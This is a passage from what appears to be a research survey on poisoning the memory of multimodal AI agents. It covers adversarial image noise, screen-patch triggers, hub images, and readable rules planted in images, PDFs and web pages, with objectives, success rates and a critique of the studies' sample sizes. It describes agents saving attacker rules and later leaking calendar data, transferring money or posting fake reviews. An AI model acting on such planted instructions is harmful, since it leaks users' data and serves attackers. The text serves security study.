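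### Building the noise on public encoders

For both modes, the attacker looks for noise $\delta$ that makes the source picture $x$ resemble the target picture $x^{*}$ and its caption $c^{*}$:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal L_{\text{OT}}(x+\delta,x^{*})+\lambda\,\mathrm{sim}\big(E_v(x+\delta),E_t(c^{*})\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\frac{16}{255}$$

The first term uses three public CLIP-type encoders to compare the two pictures, both as wholes and by their local features. It sorts the local features into ten clusters and pairs the clusters by optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The second term moves the picture toward the target's caption, because many memories store a description.

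An image that fools only two of the three encoders is less likely to fool an unknown one. The method therefore gives each encoder a weight proportional to $e^{-s}$, where $s$ is the similarity achieved on it so far. With similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the weights are 0.27, 0.33 and 0.40, so the encoder with the lowest similarity gets the most weight. One image takes 1,000 steps, or 10 to 15 minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

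### Results on five memory systems

MuRAG, as tested here, keeps a flat list of turns with their pictures. UniversalRAG adds a router that decides whether to search text or images. NGMemory links turns with similar embeddings and follows the links when it searches. AUGUSTUS builds a similar graph but also tags each turn with concepts from its text, and half of the search score depends on these tags. Mem0 has a language model convert each turn into short written facts, while the other four systems keep the raw picture.

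The table shows the results with GPT-4o as the generator.

| Memory system | Poisoning: planted picture retrieved | Poisoning: success | Injection: planted picture retrieved | Injection: success | Successes out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuRAG | 91.7% | 81.5% | 100% | 75.0% | 12 |
| UniversalRAG | 89.2% | 79.3% | 93.8% | 56.3% | 9 |
| Mem0 | 69.5% | 61.8% | 87.5% | 37.5% | 6 |
| AUGUSTUS | 54.4% | 48.3% | 62.5% | 43.8% | 7 |
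| NGMemory | 41.9% | 37.2% | 100% | 81.3% | 13 |

The average success rate is 61.6% for poisoning and 58.8% for injection, although the abstract gives 58.4% for injection. Bouzidi and colleagues also ran both modes with the real target picture in place of the altered one that imitates it. For injection, the real and altered pictures each succeeded in 47 of 80 attempts.

The poisoning success rates add little to the retrieval rates. In all five systems, the success rate is eight-ninths of the retrieval rate, to within rounding. Systems that handle images so differently are unlikely to produce the same ratio by chance, so the success rate seems to be the retrieval rate multiplied by a constant. Another table in the paper lists UniversalRAG's success rate as 89.2%, equal to its retrieval rate, instead of 79.3%.

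The drop in correct answers measures harm better than the attack success rate does, and it ranks the five systems differently. NGMemory had the lowest attack success rate but the largest drop. A model judged 77.8% of its answers correct before poisoning and 57.1% after. Mem0 had the smallest drop, from 62.1% to 50.0%.

### What sixteen questions can show

The injection percentages in the paper's table are almost certainly based on 16 questions per system. The test plan puts 16 planted turns into each set of conversations, four for each of four themes. All 20 of the success and retrieval rates for GPT-4o, with real and altered target pictures, are multiples of one-sixteenth. If there had been 80 questions, one for every planted turn in all five sets of conversations, only about one rate in five would be a multiple of one-sixteenth by chance.

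With so few questions, the success rates are very uncertain. Mem0's 6 out of 16 is consistent with a true rate between 18% and 61%, and NGMemory's 13 out of 16 with one between 57% and 93% (95% intervals). If these two systems were equally vulnerable, a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time. But five systems make ten pairs, so one such gap is weak evidence of a real difference. MuRAG and NGMemory differ by a single question.

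The order of the systems also changes with the generator. With GPT-4o-mini, Bouzidi and colleagues reported counts of 7 for UniversalRAG, 6 for NGMemory, and 5 each for MuRAG and AUGUSTUS, the four systems that keep raw pictures. The results support the claim that all five systems are vulnerable, but not a ranking of them.

A separate test of whether the attack fades had the same weakness, since its rates appear to come from only 20 questions each. It placed zero, three or six ordinary turns between the altered picture and the question. The attack succeeded 45%, 55% and 50% of the time on NGMemory, and 65%, 45% and 75% on UniversalRAG. Bouzidi and colleagues conclude that UniversalRAG becomes more vulnerable over time, but its rate fell by about four questions before rising by about six. Six turns is also a short interval for a memory that should last for months.

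### How much the pixels contributed

Bouzidi and colleagues present LUCID as an attack that changes only pixels. They report no test of the planted turn with an unaltered photograph, so the success rate without noise is unknown and may be well above zero. The planted answer is "yes" for the exercise and allergy themes, which make up half the questions, and a model might give that answer anyway. The user's message in the planted turn also resembles the later question, which helps the system retrieve the turn whatever the picture shows. The noise must have contributed something, because blurring the pictures first with a filter weakened the attack.

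According to the main text, the target's caption never appears in any text field of an injected turn, but the appendix describes a script that puts it in the turn's caption field. In the poisoning tests, the stored text of attacked entries overlapped with the original by about 0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical, so some of the text changed. This change is the intended effect of the noise if the memory system itself captioned the altered picture, but if the test script supplied the caption, that text contributed to the attack's effect.

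*Visual Inception* (Qian, 2026) tested a simulated shopping agent that searched a memory of the user's photographs by their CLIP embeddings. The attacker added noise to a photograph to move its embedding toward a product the attacker wanted to promote. The agent's recommendation matched the attacker's goal in 85.1% of cases. Qian compared the agent's plans with and without the planted photograph, along with clean controls, to find out how many of these matches depended on it, and arrived at 82.3%. However, one of the encoders used to build the noise was the memory's own, so the retriever was familiar to the attacker.

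### From noise to an ordinary sentence

In Mem0, the noise can still have an effect after the image is gone. When the pasta photograph arrives, a vision-language model writes a description of it. If the noise works, the description is of a bowl of fruit. A language model then splits the turn into facts, one of which might read "The user's dish is a bowl of fresh fruit." Mem0 stores this sentence and later searches only such facts.

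Once the fact is stored as text, it contains no noise, so compressing, blurring or re-encoding images can no longer remove the attack. The text is also fluent and plausible, so a text filter is unlikely to reject it. It would survive a change of encoder, which might defeat noise in a stored image.

The noise has to work only once, when the agent saves the picture. But this is harder than misleading an encoder that compares embeddings, because the noise must also mislead a model that writes a full description. LUCID's objective includes a caption term for this purpose.

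However, Mem0's results don't isolate this route. The system has an option to reattach the picture to the retrieved facts, so the generator may have seen the altered photograph as well as the false sentence. Conversely, a memory that keeps pictures often keeps the agent's replies too. If the agent once told the user that the photograph showed fruit, that false statement would be in memory even without a captioning step.

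### A picture that stays in the conversation

In *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, Schlarmann and Hein (2026) attack a chatbot that has no stored memory. A user finds an attractive picture online, shares it with the chatbot and asks where it was taken. The chatbot answers normally, then helps with other subjects. When the user later asks which stock to buy, the chatbot recommends GameStop.

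The "memory" in the title is the model's context, the input that it processes again at every turn. The picture stays in the context until the conversation ends, so its noise can influence every reply. A new conversation starts without the picture, and the effect carries over only if an agent saves the picture or the advice it gave.

The attacker needs white-box access to the model and optimizes the altered picture $\tilde x$ for two replies at once:

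$$\max_{\tilde x}\ \log P(y_a\mid t_a,\tilde x)+\log P(y^{*}\mid c^{(k)},t^{*},\tilde x)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\lVert\tilde x-x\rVert_\infty\le\frac{8}{255}$$

Here $t_a$ is the user's first question, $y_a$ an ordinary answer to it, $t^{*}$ the question about stocks, $y^{*}$ the attacker's reply, and $c^{(k)}$ the conversation before turn $k$. The first term, benign anchoring, keeps the model's early behavior normal. Without it, the model tends to answer unrelated questions with the attacker's reply, which makes the user suspicious.

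The second term uses context cycling. The attacker doesn't know when the user will ask about stocks, so the optimization varies the conversation's length. It starts with the question about stocks at turn 2, moves it one turn later every five steps, and returns to turn 2 after turn 8. Each cycle takes 35 steps, so the full run of 2,000 steps includes about 57 cycles.

Schlarmann and Hein tested three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on 20 everyday photographs and 20 pictures of landmarks. The planted replies promoted a phone, a car, a stock or a political party. They counted an attack as a success only if the planted reply appeared at the right question and none of its keywords appeared earlier. The conversations ran for up to 27 turns, although the optimization covered at most eight. More than 10,000 tokens could separate the picture from the final question.

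Schlarmann and Hein compared versions of the attack on Qwen3-VL with the GameStop reply. Optimizing for the attacker's reply alone failed almost completely after the first turn. Adding benign anchoring helped in very short conversations. Including a fixed eight-turn conversation improved results considerably at all lengths, and context cycling gave the best results, especially after several turns. The full attack sometimes succeeded on every model with every planted reply, including one that recommended an "Apple iCar", which doesn't exist. They plot these success rates by turn. Each set has 20 pictures, so one picture changes a rate by 5 percentage points. Rewording the questions lowered success slightly.

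The keyword check misses some side effects. In one conversation that the paper presents as a success, Qwen2.5-VL answered a question about organizing email by saying that the picture couldn't help with that. In another, it suggested Seville for a holiday because the picture showed a landmark there. A user might notice such replies, but an attacker can test many pictures in advance and publish only those that work.

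Benign anchoring would probably make this attack fail in a memory that stores only captions. For the everyday photographs, the first question asks for a short caption, and the optimization favors noise that leaves the model's usual caption unchanged. The agent would store an accurate sentence and discard the picture along with the noise. LUCID instead makes the model describe the wrong picture.

### What survives in each format

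In the table, "measured" means a published test used this payload in this format. "Inferred" means the entry follows from how the format works or from tests without an attack.

| Format | Pixel noise | Visible text | False visual content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw picture in the conversation | Survives (measured) | Survives (inferred) | Survives (inferred) |
| Embedding with a pointer to the picture | Survives (measured) | Survives (inferred) | Survives (measured with whole substituted pictures) |
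| Caption, summary or extracted facts | Pixels disappear, but a false description can remain (measured in Mem0, perhaps with the picture attached) | Survives if the captioning model copies it (inferred) | A wrong main subject survives, and a small wrong detail may not (inferred) |
| Graph node with the picture | Survives (measured) | Survives (inferred) | Survives (measured with whole substituted pictures) |
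| Rule in a text file | Disappears unless the agent misreads the picture when it writes the rule (inferred) | Can become a rule (measured) | Can become a false statement (inferred) |

The substituted pictures are LUCID's real target pictures, which had matching false captions, so they don't show how well a false picture works without false text.

*MemEye* (2026), a benchmark of visual memory, compares memories that keep the original images with otherwise identical ones that replace them with dense captions. The captions usually preserve information about the scene but often lose exact attributes, small text and the identity of a particular object. In a memory that keeps only captions, these omissions would stop the attack by Liang and colleagues, which works only if the altered detail reaches the generator.

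Captioning could make visible text in an image more dangerous. Mem0 prompts for any legible text when it captions an image, so a command in a picture could enter memory as text. In tests by Liu, Xu and colleagues, models followed commands in plain text more often than the same commands in page images. Rules planted by Huang and colleagues sometimes passed similarly from a picture into a text file.

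### The missing comparison

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compares how five memory systems handle malicious text in a controlled experiment. The systems store linked notes, a graph of entities, a hierarchy of records, extracted facts, or linked semantic and episodic memories. The experiment adds one malicious text to the result of a tool call, then lets the agent continue with ordinary tasks. A model classifies whether each memory stored the text verbatim, paraphrased, in fragments or not at all. All five systems were vulnerable, but later behavior differed greatly between them. Tuning the text to a particular system raised the attack's success by roughly 2% to 31%. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) also reports that a text attack sent in one email worked on both a file-based memory and Mem0.

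None of the works discussed here tests altered images while changing only the storage format. Such a test would run the same pictures, with noise, visible text or a false detail, through the same agent, encoder and generator for each format. It would also need a run with unaltered pictures, which LUCID lacks. LUCID's five systems differ in both search method and format, so even a larger sample would not show which one caused a difference in results.

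A study would also need about 170 questions per format to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 65% at the usual 5% significance level. That is more than ten times the number used for LUCID's injection results.

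## From a stored memory to later agent actions

For a planted memory to cause harm, an agent has to read the attacker's source, write something from it to memory, recall that memory in a later session and act on it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) identifies four channels for writing to an agent's memory and warns that a single malicious write can influence the agent for a long time. Most studies cover only some of these steps, so their success rates don't all measure the same thing.

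### Rules copied from pictures

Huang and colleagues tested their Persistent Memory Poisoning Attack (PMPA) on two agents, OpenClaw and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and measured both the writing of poisoned memories and their later use. Both agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3-Max, so the Claude Code results don't show how the agent behaves with Anthropic's own models.

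The researchers paired each of 30 quiz questions with each of four rules, making 120 documents. Each rule told the agent to leak data during a routine task, for example by inviting an outside account to every new calendar event. They saved each document as plain text, as a PDF and as an image. The images showed readable text and contained no optimized noise.

| Source | Claude Code saved the rule | Claude Code leaked data in the same session | OpenClaw saved the rule | OpenClaw leaked data in the same session |
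|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 47.5% | 21.7% | 54.5% | 44.7% |
| PDF | 61.9% | 32.2% | 67.2% | 49.5% |
| Plain text | 91.4% | 42.2% | 99.4% | 88.9% |

Claude Code saved 83.0% of rules phrased as a request from the user but only 48.1% of those phrased impersonally. OpenClaw saved about two-thirds with either phrasing.

When the user asked for the routine task in a later session, Claude Code leaked data in 81.7% of trials and OpenClaw in 55.5%. The calendar rule worked in 96.7% of trials on Claude Code and 87.8% on OpenClaw, but the email rule worked in 37.8% on OpenClaw. With Qwen3-Max, Claude Code leaked data in 6.4% of the sessions in which it read the file and 70.0% of the later ones, so someone who monitored only the sessions in which it read the file would have seen few leaks.

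Claude Code acted on rules more often (81.7%) than it saved them (66.9%). This would hardly be possible if both rates covered all exposures, so the 81.7% must come from memories that already contained the rule. Huang and colleagues report that rate only once for each agent, not separately for images, PDFs and text, so their results don't show whether agents act on a rule copied from an image as often as on one copied from text.

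### After five harmless interactions

To test persistence, Huang and colleagues had the agents answer questions about clean documents before the routine task. They used only DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the percentages are consistent with 30 trials per setting. The table shows how often the rule still caused a leak.

| Routine task | Claude Code, at once | Claude Code, after five | OpenClaw, at once | OpenClaw, after five |
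|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a calendar event | 96.7% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Send an email | 93.3% | 86.7% | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| Edit a document | 83.3% | 76.7% | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| Submit a form | 86.7% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 66.7% |

In Huang and colleagues' tests, the attack faded slowly. All eight rates were lower after five interactions than at the start, and their average fell from 80.4% to 66.7%. If the interactions had no effect, the chance of all eight falling would be about 1 in 256. Huang and colleagues conclude that there is no general steady decay, which is true of the intermediate results, since some rates rose after one or three interactions. Five short question-and-answer tasks are also a mild test for a memory that may last for months.

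### A trigger on the screen

In PMPA, the attack no longer needs the picture once the agent has copied the rule. Pictures have a larger role in *MemVenom*, which attacks web agents that query their memory with a screenshot of the current page. This memory is a graph whose nodes hold text and images. The attacker adds three linked parts to it: one designed to be recalled, one containing the malicious goal, and one to make the agent obey.

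The recall part depends on a trigger, a small patch that appears at a fixed place on the screen. Let $q_i^{\tau}$ be the $i$-th of $N$ sample screenshots with patch $\tau$ added, $\phi$ the image encoder of the memory search, $C_\tau$ and $C_{\text{clean}}$ the average embeddings with and without the patch, and $b_j$ the embeddings of the $B$ memories already stored. With $d$ for distance, the attacker looks for the patch that solves

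$$\min_{\tau}\ \frac1N\sum_{i} d\big(\phi(q_i^{\tau}),C_\tau\big)-\lambda_1\,d\big(C_\tau,C_{\text{clean}}\big)-\frac{\lambda_2}{NB}\sum_{i,j} d\big(\phi(q_i^{\tau}),b_j\big)$$

The first term draws all patched screenshots together, whatever page they show. The second and third push them away from ordinary screenshots and from the genuine memories, and a fourth limits how odd the patch looks. The attacker then stores the patched screenshot closest to $C_\tau$ as the recall part. Unlike a hub image, which moves a stored item toward the queries, this trigger moves the queries toward a stored item, in a region with no competing items.

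When the agent recalls this node, it also retrieves the two nodes linked to it. The goal part is an ordinary sentence that the agent receives as text. The priority part is an image designed to make the agent put recalled memories ahead of the user's request. The image combines faint noise, optimized on public surrogate encoders, with low-contrast writing. To target a different action, the attacker only has to change the goal sentence.

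### Results and ablation

The tests covered 48 combinations of three web-agent frameworks (SeeAct, LiteWebAgent and a ReAct-style agent), four models and four malicious goals. The goals were to visit a decoy page, submit a secret token, make a transfer at a fake bank and delete a file, all on local test pages. The agents recalled a planted memory at least 90% of the time in 47 of the 48 combinations. How often they then acted on it varied far more, from 29.4% to 100%.

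End-to-end success averaged 71.6% across all combinations. The 99.15% in the abstract is the highest result, from GPT-5.4 in the ReAct-style agent with the decoy page as the goal. The same model in the same agent reached only 34.75% for the bank transfer and 22.52% for the secret token. For the secret token, recall also dropped to 53.57%, which the paper doesn't explain.

The ablation used the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on SeeAct, apparently with the decoy-page goal:

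| What the attacker planted | Planted memory recalled | Agent acted on it once recalled | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, with the recall part | 96.23% | 76.47% | 73.59% |
| Text and faint writing | 96.23% | 88.24% | 84.91% |
| Text, faint writing and noise | 96.23% | 97.65% | 93.97% |
| Everything except the recall part | 0% | 94.12% | 0% |
| Everything except the priority part | 98.31% | 76.47% | 75.18% |

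The attack never started without the recall part. The priority image mattered much less, because a plain sentence in memory redirected the agent about three times in four without it. Most of the persuasion in this attack therefore comes from text, and the optimized images mainly serve to get that text recalled.

### The black-box claim and the utility figures

*MemVenom* presents its attack as black-box, which is accurate for the vision-language model that runs the agent but not for the memory. The attacker inserts text, images and links directly into the memory store before deployment. The published algorithm also takes the retrieval encoder as an input, and the objective above uses the embeddings of existing memories. A trigger built on one encoder works to some extent on others, so the attacker has less need for the exact encoder but still needs write access to the memory.

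The trigger also has to appear on the agent's screen. The harmless tasks ran on public websites, including airline and job-search pages, where an outsider would need an advertising slot or some similar way to place content on the page. Anyone with that access could write a malicious instruction there directly, but the trigger contains no readable instruction, so a filter that inspects the page's text would find nothing.

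The claim that poisoning leaves normal work intact is based on very few tasks. Nearly every utility figure is a multiple of 1/17, so each rate probably comes from 17 tasks, and one task changes the rate by 5.9 percentage points. SeeAct completed two or three tasks before poisoning and one or two afterwards. LiteWebAgent improved after poisoning in three of the four goal categories, in one case from four tasks to seven. This improvement can only be noise.

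The completion rates before poisoning show roughly how large that noise is. The memory is still clean then, so the attacker's goal shouldn't matter, yet the ReAct-style agent completed eight tasks for two of the goals, seven for another and five for the last. Across all frameworks and goals, the agents completed 56 of 204 tasks before poisoning and 62 after. These totals rule out a collapse in performance but not a modest loss.

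### Triggers that users supply themselves

Qian's attack on a shopping agent uses an altered photograph and needs no patch on the screen. The attacker optimizes the photograph both for future retrieval and for its effect on the recommendation, and it stays dormant until a shopping request retrieves it. Because the user's request is the trigger, the attacker can't choose when the attack happens, but doesn't need access at that time.

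Text attacks can use circumstances as triggers too. In *Poison Once, Exploit Forever*, Zou, Dong and colleagues (2026) study web agents that store a complete record of the pages they see and the actions they take in each task. In their example, a seller hides an instruction in the product page for a game-controller skin. The agent buys the skin for its user and saves the page's text to memory. Days later, the user asks for games worth reading about on Reddit. The agent recalls the shopping record and posts a glowing review of the skin. The payload is text, and the agents read the pages as text.

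The tests covered about 280 such pairs of tasks on copies of a shopping site, a forum and a classifieds site. The instruction almost never took effect too early, during the first task. In the second task, its success rate depended on the model and the phrasing. An instruction disguised as an urgent system message worked in 22.3% of cases on GPT-5.2 but only 2.5% on GPT-5-mini.

The highest success rate, 32.5% on GPT-5-mini, came from an instruction that applied only if the agent ran into trouble. Zou, Dong and colleagues created that trouble by dropping 40% of clicks, reversing the scrolling and scrambling typed text. Without this interference, the same instruction worked in 3.6% of cases. They conclude that frustrated agents are more susceptible to manipulation. But the instruction told the agent to act when it was struggling, so an agent that merely followed the condition would show the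 same increase. They also raised the step limit from 15 to 37 under interference, which gave the agent more chances to follow the instruction. Testing the other instructions under the same interference would separate these explanations, but they don't report such a test.

For a controlled comparison, they inserted the instruction into records of the first task and paired each record with a related second task. Their rates, like those Huang and colleagues reported later, assume that the poisoned record is already in the agent's context. Such a system saves everything to memory automatically, but it is still unknown whether its search would retrieve the poisoned record from a user's real history.

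### Images and text in matched trials

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also tests what happens after the write, using 288 cases. In one case, a note tells the agent to use a different payee in future expense summaries, and a later summary still names the wrong company after someone removes the note. All payloads in the main benchmark are text. OpenClaw and Claude Code, each running on GPT-5 and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed 59.4% to 76.4% of the rules they had saved from outside content. In 55.7% of these cases on average, the agent adopted the attacker's choice, completed the task and showed no odd behavior.

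The write rates in the main benchmark are less informative. The agents saved 75% to 92% of the rules from outside content, but the task had asked them to adopt a workflow convention, and they got a second prompt if they hadn't saved it. Each configuration also saved exactly the same share of rules for all twelve attack goals. This suggests that saving depended on the setting, such as the type of file, and hardly at all on the rule, so the 576 exposures per configuration amount to fewer than 576 independent trials.

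In a separate experiment with images, Claude Code, running on Claude Haiku 5.5, had to rank three candidates, the best scoring 92 and the worst 58. An image from the seller of the worst candidate contained a visible request to remember that candidate and rank it first in future. A new session then began with only the agent's own memory carried over. Wang, Feng and colleagues ran 240 cases with this image, 240 with a clean image and 240 with the same words as text.

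| Condition | Rule saved | Worst candidate ranked first later | Ranked first, among cases with the rule saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | – | 6 (2.5%) | – |
| Image with the request | 126 (52.5%) | 96 (40.0%) | 90 of 126 (71.4%) |
| Same words as text | 144 (60.0%) | 102 (42.5%) | 96 of 144 (66.7%) |

The agent obeyed rules saved from images about as often as rules saved from text, which fits how these memories work, since a rule is saved as a sentence whatever its source. The gap at the writing stage was much smaller than in PMPA (7.5 points versus about 45). One likely reason is that the images here went straight to the model, whereas those in PMPA probably needed an extra parsing step.

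In six of the cases with the injected image, the agent ranked the worst candidate first without having saved the rule. Wang, Feng and colleagues suggest that their memory check missed some influence. But the agent may simply have been wrong, since it also ranked the worst candidate first in six cases with a clean image, and it made the same mistake in all six of those cases with the injected image.

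The effective sample may also be smaller than 240 here. The experiment ran 40 cases in each of six orders, and every count of saved rules and adopted rankings is a multiple of six. If the same 40 cases were used in every order and gave the same results each time, the effective sample is closer to 40, and the measured write rate of 52.5% is compatible with a true rate from about 38% to 67%.

The other experiments by Wang, Feng and colleagues used text. OpenClaw saved a rule in 60% of cases when the rule concerned the kind of product the user was asking about, and in 30% when the product was a poor match. An attacker who expects a certain audience can therefore get a rule saved more often by choosing a relevant topic. The researchers also let up to four unrelated sessions pass before the test. With GPT-5, Claude Code still held the rule in 52 of 120 cases, down from 60, and acted on it in 36,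 down from 42.

### Ten matching sessions

The table lists what each later success rate counts.

| Work | Payload | What activates it | What the later rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Readable rule in an image, PDF or text file | A routine office task | Memories that already hold the rule |
| *MemVenom* | Goal as text, plus two images | A patch on the screen | Memories with entries inserted by hand |
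| Zou, Dong and colleagues | Text on a web page | Being on a certain site, or trouble there | Records that already contain the text |
| Wang, Feng and colleagues, image test | Readable request in an image | A later ranking task | All exposures, and saved rules separately |

Where the later rate counts only poisoned memories, multiplying it by the write rate gives the chance that one exposure leads to harm in one later session. With the counts from the image test:

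$$\frac{126}{240}\times\frac{90}{126}=0.525\times0.714=0.375$$

A saved rule can act more than once. Let $w$ be the write rate, $a$ the activation rate in the first matching session, and $s$ the share of that rate that survives from one session to the next. The expected number of harmful actions in $n$ matching sessions is

$$\mathbb E[H]=w\,a\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}s^{t}$$

If nothing fades ($s=1$), the image test gives an expected $0.375\times10=3.75$ harmful actions over ten sessions. The persistence tests suggest a loss of about 4% per session, since the average in PMPA fell by 17% over five interactions and GPT-5's rate in *MemHarmBench* fell by 14% over four sessions. With $s=0.96$, the sum is 8.4 and the expected number of harmful actions is 3.1. The table applies the same calculation to both studies.

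| Agent and source | Write rate | Later activation | Harm per matching session | Expected in ten, no fading | Expected in ten, 4% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, image (PMPA) | 47.5% | 81.7% | 38.8% | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Claude Code, text (PMPA) | 91.4% | 81.7% | 74.7% | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| OpenClaw, image (PMPA) | 54.5% | 55.5% | 30.2% | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| OpenClaw, text (PMPA) | 99.4% | 55.5% | 55.2% | 5.5 | 4.6 |
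| Claude Code, image (*MemHarmBench*) | 52.5% | 71.4% | 37.5% | 3.8 | 3.1 |

The PMPA rows assume that activation doesn't depend on the source of the rule, which the image test supports. All the rows also assume that nobody notices the attack. That is optimistic for the attacker when the attack produces several strange calendar invitations, but perhaps less so when it produces a slightly wrong ranking.

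The average combines two groups of users. With an image like the one in the ranking test, 47.5% of users would have no saved rule and so no harm from it, while the rest would average about seven harmful actions in ten sessions if the rules did not fade. A user's chance of at least one harmful action over those sessions would be between 37.5% and 52.5%. It would be 37.5% if some saved rules always work and others never do, and close to 52.5% if each saved rule has a separate 71.4% chance of working in every session. Running the same poisoned memory through repeated matching sessions would show where in this range the chance falls, but neither study did so.

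The calculation can't be completed for *MemVenom* or for the attack by Zou, Dong and colleagues. *MemVenom* has no write rate because the attacker adds the entries by hand. In the attack by Zou, Dong and colleagues, the write rate is close to 100% once the agent has visited the page, but the chance that a later search finds the record is unknown. If the search returned it for one matching task in five, the 32.5% on GPT-5-mini would fall to 6.5%.

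## Transfer to unseen retrievers and closed generators

Most of the pixel attacks described so far used the target's own retriever or generator to calculate the noise, which few attackers can do. A company may run a private encoder, or rent its generator from a provider that keeps the parameters secret. The attacker then has to build the image on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the hidden model. A readable rule or an edited photograph avoids this problem, because any capable model can read the rule or see the red door.

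### Why noise can work on a model it wasn't built for

Let $s_f$ be the similarity between a picture and a question as the surrogate $f$ measures it, and $s_g$ the same for the hidden model $g$. One step of the usual optimization changes each pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises $s_f$. To a first approximation, the hidden score then changes by

$$\Delta s_g\approx\varepsilon\sum_i \mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial s_f}{\partial x_i}\right)\frac{\partial s_g}{\partial x_i}=\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla s_g\rVert_1\,(2p-1)$$

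Here $p$ is the share of the hidden model's sensitivity that lies in pixels where both models agree on the direction. At $p=1$, the noise works as well as if the attacker had built it on the hidden model. It has no effect at $p=0.5$ and a fifth of the full effect at $p=0.6$. A real attack takes hundreds of steps, so the formula is only a rough guide.

Two encoders tend to agree more often than chance because many learn from captioned web pictures to place a picture near its caption, and so come to rely on similar features. Bouzidi and colleagues chose CLIP-type surrogates for this reason and expect the best transfer between models with the same architecture or training objective. Differences in input resolution, patch size and architecture reduce the agreement.

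Partial agreement may not be enough to get an image retrieved, because retrieval has a cut-off. Suppose an advertisement has a similarity of 0.10 to the lighthouse question and needs more than 0.28 to be retrieved. Noise built on the museum's own encoder would add 0.30. With $p=0.9$, transferred noise adds 0.24, which raises the similarity to 0.34, and the advertisement is retrieved. With $p=0.7$, it adds 0.12, which raises the similarity to only 0.22, and the advertisement is not retrieved.

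### Building for several models at once

Attackers try to improve transfer by optimizing one image on several surrogates. For hub images, Zhang and colleagues average the objective over $K$ encoders. Each encoder $E_k$ has its own centroid $c_k$ of the sample questions:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\big(E_k(g+\delta),\,c_k\big)$$

A pixel change that helps on all $K$ surrogates counts $K$ times as much as a change that helps by the same amount on only one, so the noise tends to target features that the models share.

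Attackers can also randomly resize, shift or crop the image before calculating the gradient at each optimization step. This tends to cancel out patterns that work only when the pixels line up exactly with the surrogate's patches. Zhang and colleagues optimized some hubs on transformed copies to help them survive image processing, but they don't report whether this also improved transfer to unseen encoders.

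An average can hide a surrogate on which the attack fails. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Medusa*, address this with invariant risk minimization, a method from machine learning that favors solutions that work in every training environment. Each surrogate serves as one environment. A simple way to apply the idea is to penalize the variance of the losses $L_k$ around their mean $\bar L$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \bar L+\beta\,\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(L_k-\bar L\big)^2$$

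Suppose one version of an image has losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 on three surrogates, and another has 0.45 on each. The first has the lower mean (0.40 against 0.45), but its variance is 0.08. Adding the variance with weight $\beta=1$ gives totals of 0.48 and 0.45, so the attacker keeps the second version, which is more likely to work on a fourth model. *Medusa* also refines the noise in nested loops, with the aim of shifting embeddings consistently across architectures.

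*Medusa* attacks medical systems that search a knowledge base with the user's scan. The attacker alters the scan, not the corpus. A patient might do this to fabricate evidence of a misdiagnosis for an insurance claim. The loss pulls the scan's embedding toward several texts that describe the false diagnosis and pushes it away from the correct reports.

Shang and colleagues tested three medical retrievers (PMC-CLIP, MONET and BiomedCLIP) and two generators on pneumonia reports and edema diagnosis. They report an average success rate above 90% with suitable parameters. This result probably doesn't carry over to planted images, because an altered query only needs to land near some of the stored texts that fit the false diagnosis, while a planted image has to outrank the best clean items. The noise in the query also doesn't have to mislead the generator directly, since the retrieved material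 carries the false diagnosis.

### Hubs on an unseen encoder

Zhang and colleagues tested transfer across four encoders by building hubs on three at a time and attacking the fourth. The table compares these hubs with hubs built directly on the target encoder, using the 25,000 MS COCO captions as queries.

| Target encoder | Ranked first, built on the target | Ranked first, built on the other three | Top ten, built on the other three | Median rank, built on the other three |
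|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 85.1% | 76.9% | 98.2% | 1 |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 84.4% | 76.2% | 98.1% | 1 |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 597 |
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 97.6% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 764 |

The two successes involve nearly the same model. ImageBind keeps the core visual encoder of OpenCLIP-ViT, and whenever one was the target, the other was among the surrogates. Their results without an attack are almost identical, with the correct image ranked first for 48.4% and 48.5% of captions. On the two encoders without such a similar surrogate, the hubs almost never ranked high enough to make the cut-off. They had still moved toward the questions, since a random image would have a median rank of about 2,500 in this gallery.

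Hubs for a single concept show the same pattern. When built on ImageBind, word-based hubs ranked first on OpenCLIP for 26.1% of targeted queries and cluster-based hubs for 100%, both about the same as on ImageBind. Transfer between other pairs of models was much weaker.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker can often guess the right encoder family because real systems use a small pool of encoders. This is a fair point about risk, but the attack then depends on guessing correctly.

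An attacker who can query the target's encoder doesn't need surrogates. Zhang and colleagues adapted Square Attack, which makes random changes to the image and keeps those that raise the score. After up to 100,000 queries per image, the hubs reached the top ten for 15.2% to 23.4% of captions, depending on the encoder. These rates were far higher than those from transfer on AudioCLIP and OpenCLIP-RN50, and far lower on the other two encoders.

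The hubs they built on OpenCLIP-ViT to attack Pinecone's image-search application are better evidence of transfer to a different model. Without an attack, the application ranked the correct bird first for only 25.4% of queries, compared with 59.5% for the public model. Pinecone's proprietary encoder therefore either differs substantially from that model or receives images prepared differently.

### Retrieval and generation tested separately

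An image that must control both the retriever and the generator can fail to transfer to a different retriever or generator. *One Pic is All it Takes* tests this by changing one model at a time. The table shows results for the attack on a single question, averaged over all combinations of three retrievers and three generators. As before, "answer match" compares the generator's reply with the false answer.

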